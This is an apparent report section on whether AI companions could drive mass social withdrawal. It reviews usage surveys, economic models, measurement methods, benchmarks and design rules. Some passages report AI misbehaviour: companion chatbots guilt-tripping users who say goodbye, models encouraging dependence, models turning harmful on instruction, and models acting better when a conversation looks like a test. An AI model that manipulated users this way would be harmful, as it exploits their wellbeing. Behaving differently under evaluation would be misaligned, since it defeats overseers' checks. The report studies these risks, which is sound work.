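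Most people do refuse when researchers ask them. In a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, 84% preferred reality. But the answer depends heavily on the wording. When Weijers asked instead about a stranger who had already spent about half his life in such a machine, opinion was almost evenly split. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that about three in ten people would plug into the machine, while just over half would take a pill with similar effects. People seem to object partly to the tank and the wires, which a virtual world on a phone doesn't have.

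Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in a 2010 study. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and that they could now leave it. Only about half chose to leave, whether he told them nothing about their real life or told them that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Nearly everyone should have left if a preference for reality were decisive, so part of the resistance to the machine is attachment to whatever life a person already has. The attachment that helps keep people out of a simulated world would also make them reluctant to leave once they lived in one.

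These are answers to strange hypothetical questions, mostly from small groups of students. The questions also concern a single, permanent choice, whereas people decide to keep playing a game an hour at a time. Someone who would never agree to spend a lifetime in a generated world might still spend most evenings there, and no experiment on Nozick's machine has tested that possibility.

De Brigard's third version may be the most relevant to social withdrawal. He asked some students to imagine that their lives were a simulation and that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 87% chose to stay in the simulation. Recluses in Japan and Korea most often trace their withdrawal to losing a job or failing to find one. If generated worlds hold people for years, the first will probably be people who have lost jobs or can't find work.

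## Could individual withdrawal spread through a whole society?

AI companions or generated worlds could cause mass social withdrawal only if very many people used them heavily, or if the users' absence changed how other people live.

### How many people use AI for company

A third of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, according to the survey that Kirk and colleagues gave their 2,028 participants before the trial. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Younger people were more likely to have tried it, with a 60-year-old's odds a little under half of a 20-year-old's. Heavy users of AI in general were 11 times as likely as others to have used it this way.

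Only 5% had used an AI designed for companionship, while 68% had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT. These seem to be shares of the people who had used AI for company. If so, dedicated apps had reached fewer than 2% of British adults.

American teenagers use companions more. *Living with AI Companions* cites a 2025 survey by Robb and Mann in which roughly three-quarters had tried one and more than half used one at least a few times a month. But using a companion a few times a month is much less than social withdrawal would involve.

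User totals for individual products are also hard to interpret. Character.ai had 20 million monthly users, and hundreds of other companion apps had recently launched, according to The Economist's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging*. General assistants have many more users, but people mostly use them for purposes other than companionship. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages discussed relationships or personal reflection, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance and 23.9% for writing.

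None of these figures shows how many minutes people spend, which matters most for displacement. Suppose the 4% of adults who use AI for company every day do so for an hour on average. Averaged over all adults, that is 2.4 minutes a day. If all of that time replaced face-to-face socializing, and if Britons socialized for 35 minutes a day as Americans do, average socializing time would fall by 7%. If only a quarter of it did, the fall would be less than 2%. At today's level of use, companions are therefore unlikely to have changed national averages much, though the effect on teenagers could be larger.

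The hour is an assumed average, and actual use could be very uneven. If 90% of daily users spent 15 minutes a day and the other 10% spent five hours, the heavier users would account for about 70% of the total time and make up 0.4% of adults.

### Free time is worth more when others are free

*Time as a Network Good* (Young and Lim, 2014) argues that the value of free time depends on how many other people are free at the same time. It compares workers with the unemployed, using two data sets with more than half a million respondents. The unemployed got comparatively little out of their free weekdays. Their well-being rose at weekends almost as much as that of workers, and fell again when the working week began, even though they had as much free time on Tuesday as on Saturday. Both groups spent far more time with other people at weekends, which explains much of the rise.

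Someone who stops working while most others keep ordinary hours has five rather empty days a week, which discourages people from dropping out. An AI companion is as available on a Tuesday morning as on a Saturday night, so it could make solitary free time more attractive and weaken one reason to keep the same hours as everyone else.

A change in behavior can also spread because people coordinate their time with others. Marginal Revolution's *Coordination Failure in Work and Leisure Makes People Poor and Unhappy* (2016) explains that people's wish to work at the same time as others amplifies economic shocks and can contribute to business cycles. The same could happen with leisure, since each person who stays in on Saturday makes going out a little less worthwhile for their friends.

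A made-up example shows how this could tip a whole group. Suppose an evening out is worth 2 to each member if no friends come and 10 if they all do, with a value of 2 + 8p when a share p of them come. If an evening with an AI companion is worth 5, going out is better whenever p is above 3/8. If the companion improves and an evening with it is worth 7, going out is better only when p is above 5/8.

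If everyone was going out before, they still will, because an evening out together is worth 10 and an evening at home is worth 7. But the group is now more fragile. Suppose illness, exams or a new baby keeps half of them at home for a month. With the old companion, the others would keep meeting and the absent ones would come back, but with the better one, the others stay at home too and the meetings stop. Everyone is then worse off, and nobody can fix this by going out alone, which is worth only 2.

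### Products that their own users would rather not exist

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured a trap of this general kind for TikTok and Instagram. They offered more than 1,000 American college students real money to deactivate an account for four weeks, and first asked each student's price for doing so while everyone else stayed on the platform. They then described a larger scheme in which all participating students at the same university would deactivate, and promised to run it if they could recruit two-thirds of the students there. Students stated their price for leaving if the other participants were also asked to leave, and finally how much they would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone to leave, including themselves.

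| Average valuation, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted for leaving when other participants were asked to | $40 | $36 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| What students without an account would pay for everyone to leave | $67 | $39 |
| Users who were worse off because the product exists | 64% | 48% |

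The students wanted to be paid to quit the apps on their own, but they would have paid to have everybody quit. When the researchers asked the students why they still used the apps, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

Dislike of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones, might have produced the same answers. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with navigation apps, which students were glad to have even when they considered everyone's use together. Students might also have doubted that the scheme would happen. On average, they gave the Instagram version about a 45% chance, but those who thought it more likely valued the product even more negatively. In the published version, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) again found that the two platforms benefit users by the standard measure but harm them once the calculation includes the effect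 on non-users.

AI companions don't fully fit this pattern, because people without one don't miss out on their friends' activity the way a student who leaves Instagram does. A trap could still form indirectly, as in the example of the evenings out. If enough people stay at home, their remaining friends may take up a companion because it is better than an empty evening, and may still wish that nobody had one. No study has tested whether companion users feel this way, but the same experiment would work with groups of friends in place of universities.

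### A simple multiplier

Economists often use a multiplier to describe how a change spreads. Suppose that every hour of social time that one person gives up leads others to give up a further m hours between them. Those m hours lead to m² more, and so on, and the total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

as long as m is below 1. If m is 0.2, the total is 1.25 times the original withdrawal. If m is 0.5 it is twice as large, and if m is 0.8 it is five times as large. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and withdrawal would continue until something outside the formula stopped it. The multiplier can also work the other way. If people respond to a friend's absence by calling round or by making new friends, m is negative, and at −0.2 the total is only 0.83 times the original.

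Most of the uncertainty is in m. If Anna stops meeting Ben for an hour a week, Ben loses that hour too unless he finds someone else to spend it with. For withdrawal to spread further, Ben must also see less of Carla, which doesn't follow automatically. It might happen because he gets used to staying in, or because Anna used to organize things for all three. In a group activity such as five-a-side football, one absence can cancel the evening for nine other people, though players usually find a substitute. A constant m therefore probably overstates the later rounds in most friendships and understates the first round in some groups.

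There is little direct evidence on the size of m. In Olken's Javanese villages, visits seemed to fall most for households without a television, which suggests that people who hadn't adopted the new medium lost company too. *A Gift of Time* points towards a smaller m. It examined couples in Japan and Korea after legal limits permanently cut one spouse's working hours, and found hardly any sign that the other spouse changed how they used their time outside work. People who live together might be expected to influence each other most, but a husband who comes home earlier may not affect his wife in the way that a friend who stops coming out affects the rest of the group.

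People who use chatbots might affect others through the habits they form, as well as through their absence. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, argue that people carry habits formed with chatbots into their exchanges with one another, which spreads those habits through social networks. Someone used to a chatbot's endless patience might become a more demanding friend, or a more considerate one. This mechanism is a hypothesis, with no estimate of its strength.

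If m is above zero, trials on individuals miss part of the effect. People who gave up AI for two weeks saw more of other people, who must have had more company too, but the experiment recorded only the participants' own social contact.

### Two scenarios

The shortcut from the research on video games can give a rough idea of how far working hours might fall if companions improved. The estimated rise in the value of free time is s × g / η̄, where s is the product's share of leisure, g is the growth in its use that comes from better quality, and η̄ is 1.19. Multiplying the result by 0.86 gives the percentage fall in hours worked. The scenarios below are for young American men because researchers estimated the inputs for that group. The same calculation would work for generated worlds.

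They rest on these assumptions:

- Young men have 63.4 hours of leisure a week, including sleep and meals beyond seven hours a day. They socialize for 7.6 hours and work for 36.6, as in 2014–2017.
- In the modest scenario, companions take 2% of that leisure, averaged over users and non-users, and better quality raises their use by 20%.
- In the large scenario, companions take 10% and better quality doubles their use. The percentages are changes in logarithms, as before, so a doubling counts as 69%.
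- People use the product more because they enjoy it more, and they can choose how many hours they work.
- A quarter of the added companion time comes out of socializing. Nobody has measured this share.

| | Modest scenario | Large scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Companion time at the start | 11 minutes a day | 54 minutes a day |
| Rise in the value of free time | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| Fall in working hours | 0.3% (6 minutes a week) | 5.0% (1 hour 50 minutes a week) |
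| Fall in socializing, no spread to others | 1% | 21% |
| Fall in socializing, m = 0.5 | 2% | 42% |

The modest scenario would be almost impossible to notice, even though it assumes more than four times as much companion use as the earlier guess for British adults. In the large scenario, the effect on work is over twice the disputed estimate for video games. Even before the doubling, companions would have to take up about as much of young men's time as all their games and leisure computing did in 2014–2017.

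The estimated fall in work is proportional to the share of leisure, its growth and the responsiveness of hours to pay. If only people with jobs adjusted their hours, the responsiveness would be 0.54 instead of 0.86, and the fall would be 3.1% instead of 5.0%. If the share of leisure rose from 10% to 20% as use doubled, it would be better to use the average of 15%, which gives a fall of 7.5%. That is probably a little high, because people ration all their leisure activities, including this one, as free time becomes more valuable. If half of the growth came from clingy goodbyes and similar tactics rather than from enjoyment, only the other half would count towards g, and the fall would be 2.5%.

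The effect on socializing is much less certain. When young men's computer time grew by 2.7 hours a week, their socializing fell by only 0.2 hours. If the same small share of companion time came from socializing, socializing in the large scenario would fall by 6% instead of 21%. The leisure model implies a fall of only about 3%, because socializing had the lowest slope of any activity. But the model assumes that companions are no closer a substitute for time with friends than for napping. If companions provide much of what people want from friends, socializing could fall by well over 3%.

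A 21% fall would roughly equal the decline in American socializing over the past 20 years. If it lasted, it would count as mass social withdrawal even if withdrawal did not spread from person to person. A 3% fall would not count, and the gap between the two figures comes almost entirely from what companion time replaces.

### What would hold withdrawal back

Most people have to earn a living. The shortcut partly allows for this, since it predicts that people will work slightly fewer hours a week, not that large numbers will quit. To stop working altogether, a person needs a pension or someone else to pay the rent.

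Novelty also fades, as it did for warm chatbots within a month of daily conversations. Better quality alone is therefore less likely to double the use of a product that people already know well, although people can keep using something after the novelty has gone.

Only 21% of people with AI romantic partners prefer communicating with AI to communicating with a real person, according to a figure cited by Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank. These people are about the most likely group to prefer AI. But a preference for people doesn't help much if no suitable person is around, and someone who generally prefers a friend's company may still choose a chatbot on a tired weekday evening.

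Heavy use may also stay limited to a small group. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025) concludes that the risk seems to be concentrated among heavy users, who are often vulnerable and isolated, and have shown signs of dependency and something like withdrawal symptoms when a service shut down. If so, most people will continue to use AI for company occasionally, with little effect on their social lives, while a small number develop serious problems.

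This looks like the most likely outcome on present evidence. Mass withdrawal would require ordinary users to behave like today's heaviest users, and there is no sign yet that they are starting to. However, daily users are a small minority partly because the products are new, and today's teenagers have adopted them much faster than adults.

### Withdrawal among people who are already isolated

If heavy use stays concentrated, it matters a great deal who the heavy users are. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) describes two competing ideas. One, compensation, is that people whose social needs go unmet are more open to an AI companion. The other, "rich get richer," is that people who already have plenty of friends get the most out of any communication technology, as extraverts did with the early internet. The paper also cites research that finds little or no direct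 link between lacking company and starting to use an AI companion.

Isolated people seem to use AI companions differently from other users. In the Stanford study of about 1,100 Character.ai users, those with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to the chatbots for companionship, according to the technology news site DIGIT. It was also among these users that intense use was associated with lower well-being. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), which summarizes the wider literature, similarly reports that heavy and emotionally dependent use can displace human contact, particularly for people who already have little human support.

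The two accounts can both be right, and together they would widen existing gaps in social connection. A student with many friends might rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot and then have it, while a student with no friends might use the same chatbot as a substitute for the conversation, and both might feel better that evening.

National averages would barely change if companions reduced human contact only among people who were already isolated. Suppose one person in ten socializes for only 10 minutes a day and the other nine for about 38, for an average of about 35. If companions halved the isolated group's contact and didn't affect anyone else's, the average would fall by half a minute, but the ratio between the two groups would go from nearly four to one to nearly eight to one. If the companions were good at comforting people, loneliness might even fall in the isolated group,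 so the gap in loneliness could shrink even though the gap in human contact had grown.

A person with few friends affects few people by staying at home, so the multiplier m should be low where withdrawal is most likely. This makes a chain reaction through the whole society less probable. But two isolated people may be each other's only friend, and when one of them withdraws, the other can be left with no friends.

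Some isolated people might instead benefit from AI companions. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also lists possible benefits, and suggests that companions might particularly help people who face barriers to ordinary social life, for instance because of a disability. It also suggests that companions could help users feel they belong in human groups.

### Job loss as another cause

AI could also cause withdrawal by taking jobs, whether or not people use AI companions. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that many AI researchers think a system able to do most cognitive tasks could quickly replace human labour and lead to mass unemployment. It argues that societies would then need redistribution, such as a wealth tax and a universal basic income. This argument is conditional on future systems and gives no date, but joblessness is already strongly linked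 to withdrawal in Japan and Korea.

Past cuts in working hours give some idea of how people would use time freed from work. Japan around 1990 and Korea in the early 2000s lowered their standard working hours, which made overtime more expensive for employers. *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time* (Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh) compared time diaries from before and after the cuts and found that all of the freed time went to leisure and personal care, and none to housework. These people mostly kept their jobs and colleagues, so their experience may not be much of a guide to unemployment.

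The leisure model suggests how the unemployed might divide their extra time. If a young man's leisure grew by a third, about 21 hours a week, the estimated slopes imply that his computer time would double, from about 6 hours to 12. His socializing would rise by only 14%, or about an hour. Companions might follow the same pattern as games, since they too are available at any time and need no one else to be free. (The researchers estimated the slopes from much smaller differences in leisure, so this is a stretch.)

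In this example, the young man works less, spends more time on screens and spends more of his time alone, but the AI companion caused none of these changes. He may still see slightly more of his friends, but he has lost the daily company of colleagues, which time diaries don't count as socializing. Anyone who compared him with an employed man would find that he uses AI companions more and is alone more, and could easily conclude that the companion had isolated him.

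The two causes could also reinforce each other. Someone who loses a job has free weekdays, and a companion makes them easier to bear, so the person may search less hard for work. A basic income would relieve hardship, but it would also remove some of the financial pressure that now limits withdrawal. Large-scale job loss, with companions prolonging its effects, seems a more plausible route to mass social withdrawal than companions drawing contented workers out of their jobs.

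Unemployment might isolate each person less if it were widespread than it does now. Young and Lim found that free weekdays are worth little when everyone else is at work. If many people lost their jobs at once, their friends would more often be free on weekdays too, provided they could still afford to go out.

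## Which measurements would detect it early?

A company could detect displacement years before a national survey does, because it records how much people use its product and can randomly choose who gets a new feature. But it can't tell from time spent, messages and return visits what that use replaces.

### Measures for a product

These five measures would be more informative. In the first, C is hours spent with other people and U is hours spent using the product. The subscript 1 marks people who have the product, and 0 marks a randomly chosen group without it.

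| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Company lost per hour of use | D = (C₀ − C₁) / (U₁ − U₀) |
| Gap between wanting and liking | G = trend in wanting − trend in liking, each in standard deviations per month |
| Distress at separation | Distress at losing the companion − distress at losing another favourite app |
| Concentration of use | Minutes used by the heaviest 1% of users / minutes used by everyone |
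| Pressure at goodbye | Goodbyes that get a manipulative reply / all goodbyes |

Suppose people with a companion use it for 40 minutes a day, while the group without it spends 10 minutes a day on a rival. If the first group spends 60 minutes a day with other people and the second spends 66, D is 6/30, or 0.2, which means 12 fewer minutes with other people per hour of use. A negative D would mean the companion leads people to spend more time with others. The scenarios in the previous section assumed 0.25, and the figures for young men's computer use imply about 0.07, though they don't come from a randomized experiment. D can exceed 1 if half an hour with a chatbot leads someone to skip a whole evening out.

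Kirk and colleagues sorted people by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell, which is too imprecise for monitoring. When a person's answers are noisy, the model pulls that person's estimated trend towards the group average. Average separation distress was rising, so unclear cases would tend to be counted as rising. A monitoring programme should measure the size of the gap between wanting and liking, and compare it between randomly assigned versions of a product.

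The wording of questions about separation affects how much attachment they detect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which Replika users imagined losing their companion, a pet or various other products. They didn't expect to be much more disappointed about losing the companion than about losing other technologies, but they expected to mourn it more than anything else except a pet. A question about disappointment alone would have missed most of the attachment. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) offers a full questionnaire on emotional bonds with AI, which includes separation anxiety as one dimension.

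Behaviour can be hard to interpret. The high goodbye rate for Kirk and colleagues' coldest chatbot may reflect politeness more than attachment, and 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to it felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other settings. Outages and updates provide better evidence because people lose something they use. When Replika removed erotic role-play, its users' Reddit posts expressed more sadness and loss than ChatGPT users' posts did after the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

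Heavy users' share of total time can mislead when reported alone. In the earlier example, a tenth of daily users account for about 70% of the time. If everyone else doubles their use, that share drops to 53%, although no heavy user has cut back. Companies should therefore publish how many hours the heaviest 1% of users spend, as well as their share of the total.

The goodbye measure is the easiest for outsiders to check. De Freitas and colleagues had two people code each reply and kept only the cases on which both agreed. They tested each app with 200 goodbyes, so although the wellness app gave no manipulative replies, its true rate could still be up to about 1.5%. The researchers also sent each goodbye after only four exchanges, whereas real users say goodbye more often in long conversations, including over half of the longest ones. Counting the messages users send after saying goodbye would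 be a poor substitute for coding the app's replies, because annoyed users sent more messages without staying longer.

### What existing tests measure

Most published tests examine what a chatbot writes, not what happens to its users. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built one such test, *INTIMA*, from 53 detailed Reddit accounts of companionship with ChatGPT. They identified types of user behaviour, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and had three language models write prompts for each type, 368 in total. Another model, Qwen-3, rated each reply as low, medium or high on eight traits. Four encourage companionship: flattery or agreement, humanlike claims, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting AI as better than people. The other four set boundaries, such as directing the user to other people.

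All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 encouraged it most and Phi-4 least. Presenting AI as better than people was the rarest trait. The researchers conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 fits that conclusion, since it often resisted romantic framing but set few boundaries with distressed users. But o3-mini set more boundaries with distressed users than Claude did, which doesn't fit.

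INTIMA has several weaknesses. Each model gave one reply per prompt, so the test can't show how behaviour changes during a long conversation. Longer replies tended to score higher on every trait. Follow-up questions can count as attempts to keep the user talking, though good listeners ask them too. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used three AI judges to apply the same labels and found that all three gave different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases. This figure may make the ratings look more reliable than they are, because two judges will often match by chance when there are only three possible ratings, and judges can share a bias.

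HumaneBench, from a Silicon Valley group called Building Humane Technology, also tests how easily a developer could turn a model against its users. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that the benchmark tested 15 models with 800 prompts on subjects such as body image and unhealthy attachment. According to ForkLog, 67% of the models turned harmful when instructed to disregard human interests, and only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well. This is relevant to companion apps because their makers write such instructions themselves. Bellan (2025), in *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing*, reports that nearly all the models encouraged more use when users showed signs of unhealthy engagement. These results are from 2025, and companies have since replaced the four models named above.

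MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes the largest test, which uses 48,540 whole simulated conversations to cover 809 behaviours, each in six scenarios with ten models. In emotional conversations, models avoided soliciting further engagement only 1.7% of the time and avoided pet names 13.3% of the time. In scenarios with teenage users, they were 20 percentage points less likely to give emotional support without showing signs of encouraging dependency.

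A test that nearly every conversation fails can't distinguish a bad product from a better one, and the 1.7% may partly reflect a definition that covers harmless questions. Several definitions are still under review. The simulated users also push hard for bad behaviour, so MIT Media Lab warns that the scores don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. When outside experts rated the same examples, their agreement ranged from very poor to moderate depending on the behaviour. An automated judge can apply a contested definition consistently even if the definition is wrong.

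OpenAI has had its own test of emotional reliance since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, it checks whether a model breaks the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The most revealing results come from the voice models in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026):

| Share of acceptable replies on emotional reliance | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
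| Full model, prompts written for the test | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Full model, prompts from real users | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Mini model, prompts written for the test | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Mini model, prompts from real users | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The fall from 0.88 to 0.82 wasn't statistically significant. But neither model improved on real users' prompts, even though OpenAI built that set around cases its older voice models had handled badly, which should favour any replacement. OpenAI notes that real conversations are longer and more ambiguous. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results than the previous model's on emotional reliance among under-18s, but these also come from deliberately hard cases and don't show how often dependence occurs.

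OpenAI also estimates a new model's real violation rates by having it rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and counting the violations (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). When the company checked this method on an existing model, the estimates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates. An outside auditor could use the same method to study how a companion replies to goodbyes or how often it makes discouraging remarks about a user's friends. But because only the last reply changes, the method can't show how a user would respond over the following weeks.

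### Questionnaires for users

The UCLA Loneliness Scale is the standard questionnaire on loneliness. The full version has 20 statements, which people rate from "never" to "often", for a total between 20 and 80. Kirk and colleagues used the eight-item version, which includes the statement "I can find companionship when I want it". A person with a chatbot that answers at any hour could honestly agree, which would lower their loneliness score even if they hadn't seen a friend for months.

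The six-question Lubben Social Network Scale counts relatives and friends. For each group, it asks how many people the respondent sees or hears from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. Each answer scores 0 to 5, and a total below 12 out of 30 suggests a risk of isolation. The instructions should now say that an AI doesn't count. The score is also slow to change, since someone who used to see a friend every week and now sees them once a month gets the same score.

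Researchers should report the loneliness and social network scales separately. The most important pattern to detect here is loneliness falling while people's networks shrink, and a combined social score like Kirk and colleagues' could hide it because the two changes could cancel out.

Questionnaires on problematic use adapt the criteria for gaming disorder. They should require evidence of harm, such as missed work or cancelled plans, because someone can be very attached to a companion and still have a full life. Even a good questionnaire will greatly overcount a rare problem. If 1% of users have the problem, a questionnaire that correctly identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 5.9% of users, and about 85% of those would be false alarms. If the true share doubled to 2%, the flagged share would rise only to 6.7%, which a small survey could easily miss.

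### What time diaries would need

The American Time Use Survey already has much of what is needed. Four changes would make it useful for this question:

- **A code for AI companionship.** It should cover conversation for company or support, whatever the product, and exclude help with work or homework.
- **A question about overlap.** The survey already identifies childcare that people do during other activities, so interviewers could ask in the same way when an AI was also taking part.
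- **A record of remote company.** This would cover friends who are online or on the phone. An AI should have its own category and never count as a person present.
- **A second diary from the same person,** some months later, to show whether a lack of company lasts.

Some use will still go unreported. Few people will want to describe an AI lover to an interviewer, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics generally doesn't ask where people were or who was with them during personal care, which includes private activities. The survey also starts at age 15, so it would miss younger teenagers.

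### How small a change could a survey detect?

When researchers compare two years of a survey, the smallest change they can reliably detect is about

d = 2.8 × SD × √(2/n)

where n is the number of respondents in each year and SD is the standard deviation of their answers. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

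An SD of 90 minutes is a reasonable assumption for socializing, because most people report none on a given day and the rest average almost two hours. With 6,100 respondents, d is then about 5 minutes a day. For a subgroup of 300, such as young men, it is about 21 minutes. (The real limits are somewhat higher because the survey has to weight its respondents.)

Five minutes is nearly the whole decline in American socializing between 2015 and 2025. If D were 0.25, average companion use would have to reach about 18 minutes a day across the whole population for a comparison of two years to reliably detect the loss, and the rough guess for British adults was 2.4 minutes. A decline within a subgroup is even harder to detect. In the large scenario from the previous section, young men's socializing fell by 21%, or about 14 minutes a day, and a survey with 300 young men a year would probably miss it.

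Halving d, the smallest detectable change, takes four times as many respondents. Detecting a 2-minute change in the national average would require about 32,000 respondents a year. Pooling five years of data on each side of the comparison would lower d for young men to about 9 minutes, but that would take too long for early detection.

It would be cheaper to track the share of people who see no one outside their household than to rely on average socializing. If one American in 100 lost all contact with friends, the average would fall by about 0.35 minutes, a thirteenth of the smallest change the survey can detect. But suppose the survey also asked whether people had seen anyone outside their household in the past week, and 5% normally said no. That share would rise to about 6%. With 6,100 respondents, the smallest detectable rise is 1.1 points, so a slightly larger sample would be enough.

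### Finding the cause

A holdout group inside a company would be the most precise way to test whether companions caused a decline, which even a perfect survey couldn't show. The company would withhold a feature, such as long-term memory or unprompted messages, from a small random share of users for a year, and survey both groups about their time with other people. Chai and Meta already run randomized tests like this, but only to measure engagement. If a feature added 10 minutes of use a day and D were 0.25, users would lose 2.5 minutes a day with other people. Detecting that would take about 20,000 survey answers in each group, which a large company could collect easily but a university couldn't.

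Holdouts can miss some of the harm for two reasons. People without the feature can switch to a rival app, which shrinks the difference in use between the groups. They may also be friends with people who have the feature, so the comparison understates the harm if withdrawal spreads between friends. Randomizing whole universities or towns would avoid most of the second problem, but would require many of them.

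Researchers can run deactivation experiments without a company's help, so these are the best check on what companies report. Repeating the same experiment every year, with the same questions, would show whether giving up AI brings back more human contact as people rely on it more. Researchers should also randomly vary the payment they offer people to give up AI and record how many accept each amount. If the heaviest users demand far more money every year, that is a warning sign, and it also shows whom the experiment is missing because they turn the payment down.

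A staggered launch lets researchers study people who would never volunteer for a trial. If a company releases a product in some regions months before others, researchers can use difference-in-differences, the method used in the study of Replika users' Reddit posts, with the later regions as the comparison group. The result includes effects on people who don't use the product, as it did in Olken's study of television in Javanese villages. But the method only works if the company doesn't choose the early regions for reasons connected to social life, such as a large student population. Software also spreads across borders quickly, so the gap between launches may be too short to detect a lasting change. Generated worlds may suit this method better than chatbots, because a shortage of chips already forces companies to ration access.

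### Data access, privacy and gaming the measures

Outside researchers mostly depend on users who volunteer their records. In the Stanford snapshot of Character.ai users, only about one in five shared transcripts, and people with the most intimate conversations may be the least willing to do so. Companies' data can be incomplete too. OpenAI limited its simulation for GPT-5.6 to text-only conversations from users who allow their chats to be used to improve its models.

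Most of these measures don't require anyone to read a conversation. To calculate D, researchers need each consenting person's daily minutes of use, randomly assigned group and survey answers. A company could put these data in a secure system where approved researchers can analyze them but can't copy individual records, and publish only totals for large groups. The goodbye test requires the text of replies, but auditors can use invented users, as De Freitas and colleagues did. Researchers should also have access to experiments that a company would rather not publish, because harmless results are weak evidence if the company can choose which ones to release.

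Once a measure affects a company's reputation, the company will be tempted to improve the score without improving the product. A chatbot could end every reply with "maybe call a friend", which would raise its INTIMA score for directing users to other people even if no one called. A company could remove guilt trips from its chatbot's goodbyes but send users a needy notification the next morning. A company could also make a problem look smaller by reporting only the share of messages affected, and not the share of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

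Auditors can make this harder by changing the test prompts regularly and keeping them secret. Models may still behave better when a conversation looks like a test, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its alignment evaluations for GPT-6 Astra. D is harder to fake than a score for replies if someone other than the company conducts the survey.

### Five indicators to watch

| Indicator | Would support the hypothesis | Would count against it |
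|---|---|---|
| D, from year-long holdouts | Above about 0.2, and higher after a year than after a month | Close to zero or negative, with a margin of error that rules out 0.1 |
| Share of people who saw nobody outside their household in the past week | Rises first and most where companions spread earliest | Rises just as much where few people use them |
| Loneliness and human contact, side by side | Contact falls, even if loneliness falls too | Contact holds steady or rises |
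| Hours of the heaviest 1%, with their wanting and liking | Hours and wanting rise while liking falls | Hours level off, or heavy users cut back as liking fades |
| Yearly deactivation experiments | People regain more contact each year | Contact stays the same when people stop |

(The cut-offs for D are judgement calls.)

The most important measurements are D and the share of people with no company, interpreted together. If D is high but the national share isn't moving, companions are harming some users, but too few people use them heavily enough to change a society. If the share rises while D stays near zero, the cause is probably something else, and unemployment is the first thing to check. Researchers should report the share separately for people with and without jobs. A rise among employed people, concentrated in the places that adopted companions first, would be the hardest pattern to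 explain without companions.

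## Which design norms and laws could prevent it, and have similar limits worked?

Governments and companies have begun to restrict AI companions without waiting for such measurements. Most of the new laws deal with suicide, children and telling users that they are talking to a machine. China's rules go further and forbid companies to design a service with the goal of replacing human contact. The oldest of these laws took effect in November 2025, and none seems to have a published evaluation. The best evidence on whether they could work comes from limits on games, gambling and phones.

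### Changes to the product

Chai's and Meta's reward models learned from reactions to single replies. A company could instead ask users a month later whether they were glad they had spent time with the chatbot, and train on the answers. The main difficulty is that someone who gets 30 replies a day gives a system like Chai's about 900 labels a month but would give only one monthly answer, and the company couldn't tell which replies had led to it. The answers would be more useful for choosing between versions of a chatbot, because one answer per person is enough to compare groups randomly assigned to each version.

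Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested a related idea in 2025 with chatbots that gave shopping advice. Some were trained on ratings of the advice itself, others on ratings given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. Those trained on the later ratings misled users less. But people notice a bad purchase quickly, while losing touch with friends takes months, and an attached user may still rate the companion highly.

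Rules to make companions less relationship-seeking are hard to specify. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked when companions were moderately relationship-seeking, so a company that slightly toned down a strongly relationship-seeking companion could make people more attached to it. The median model of 2025 was already below that peak, so toning it down should reduce attachment. However, the trial found that how relationship-seeking a companion was had no effect on people's social lives.

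Chen and Hiniker suggest that a companion should match the user's level of intimacy and never try to raise it. The romance between one of their participants and a chatbot began when the chatbot wrote an essay about a topic they had been discussing and thanked its "human partner" at the end. Matching would have prevented that, but it would do little for someone already in love with a companion, because the companion would answer a declaration of love with its own. The rule would also need to limit how intimate a companion can be, whatever the user says.

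They also recommend that companions let users leave and stop ending every turn with a question. Accepting a goodbye costs a company almost nothing, but it also does little directly to reduce use, since manipulative replies add only a few seconds to a typical conversation. Messages that bring people back later may matter more, but they are difficult to regulate by content. For example, one participant's companion wished him a good day at school and said it wanted to hear that night how everything had gone, which a considerate partner might also say. Turning off notifications by default avoids having to judge which messages are sincere.

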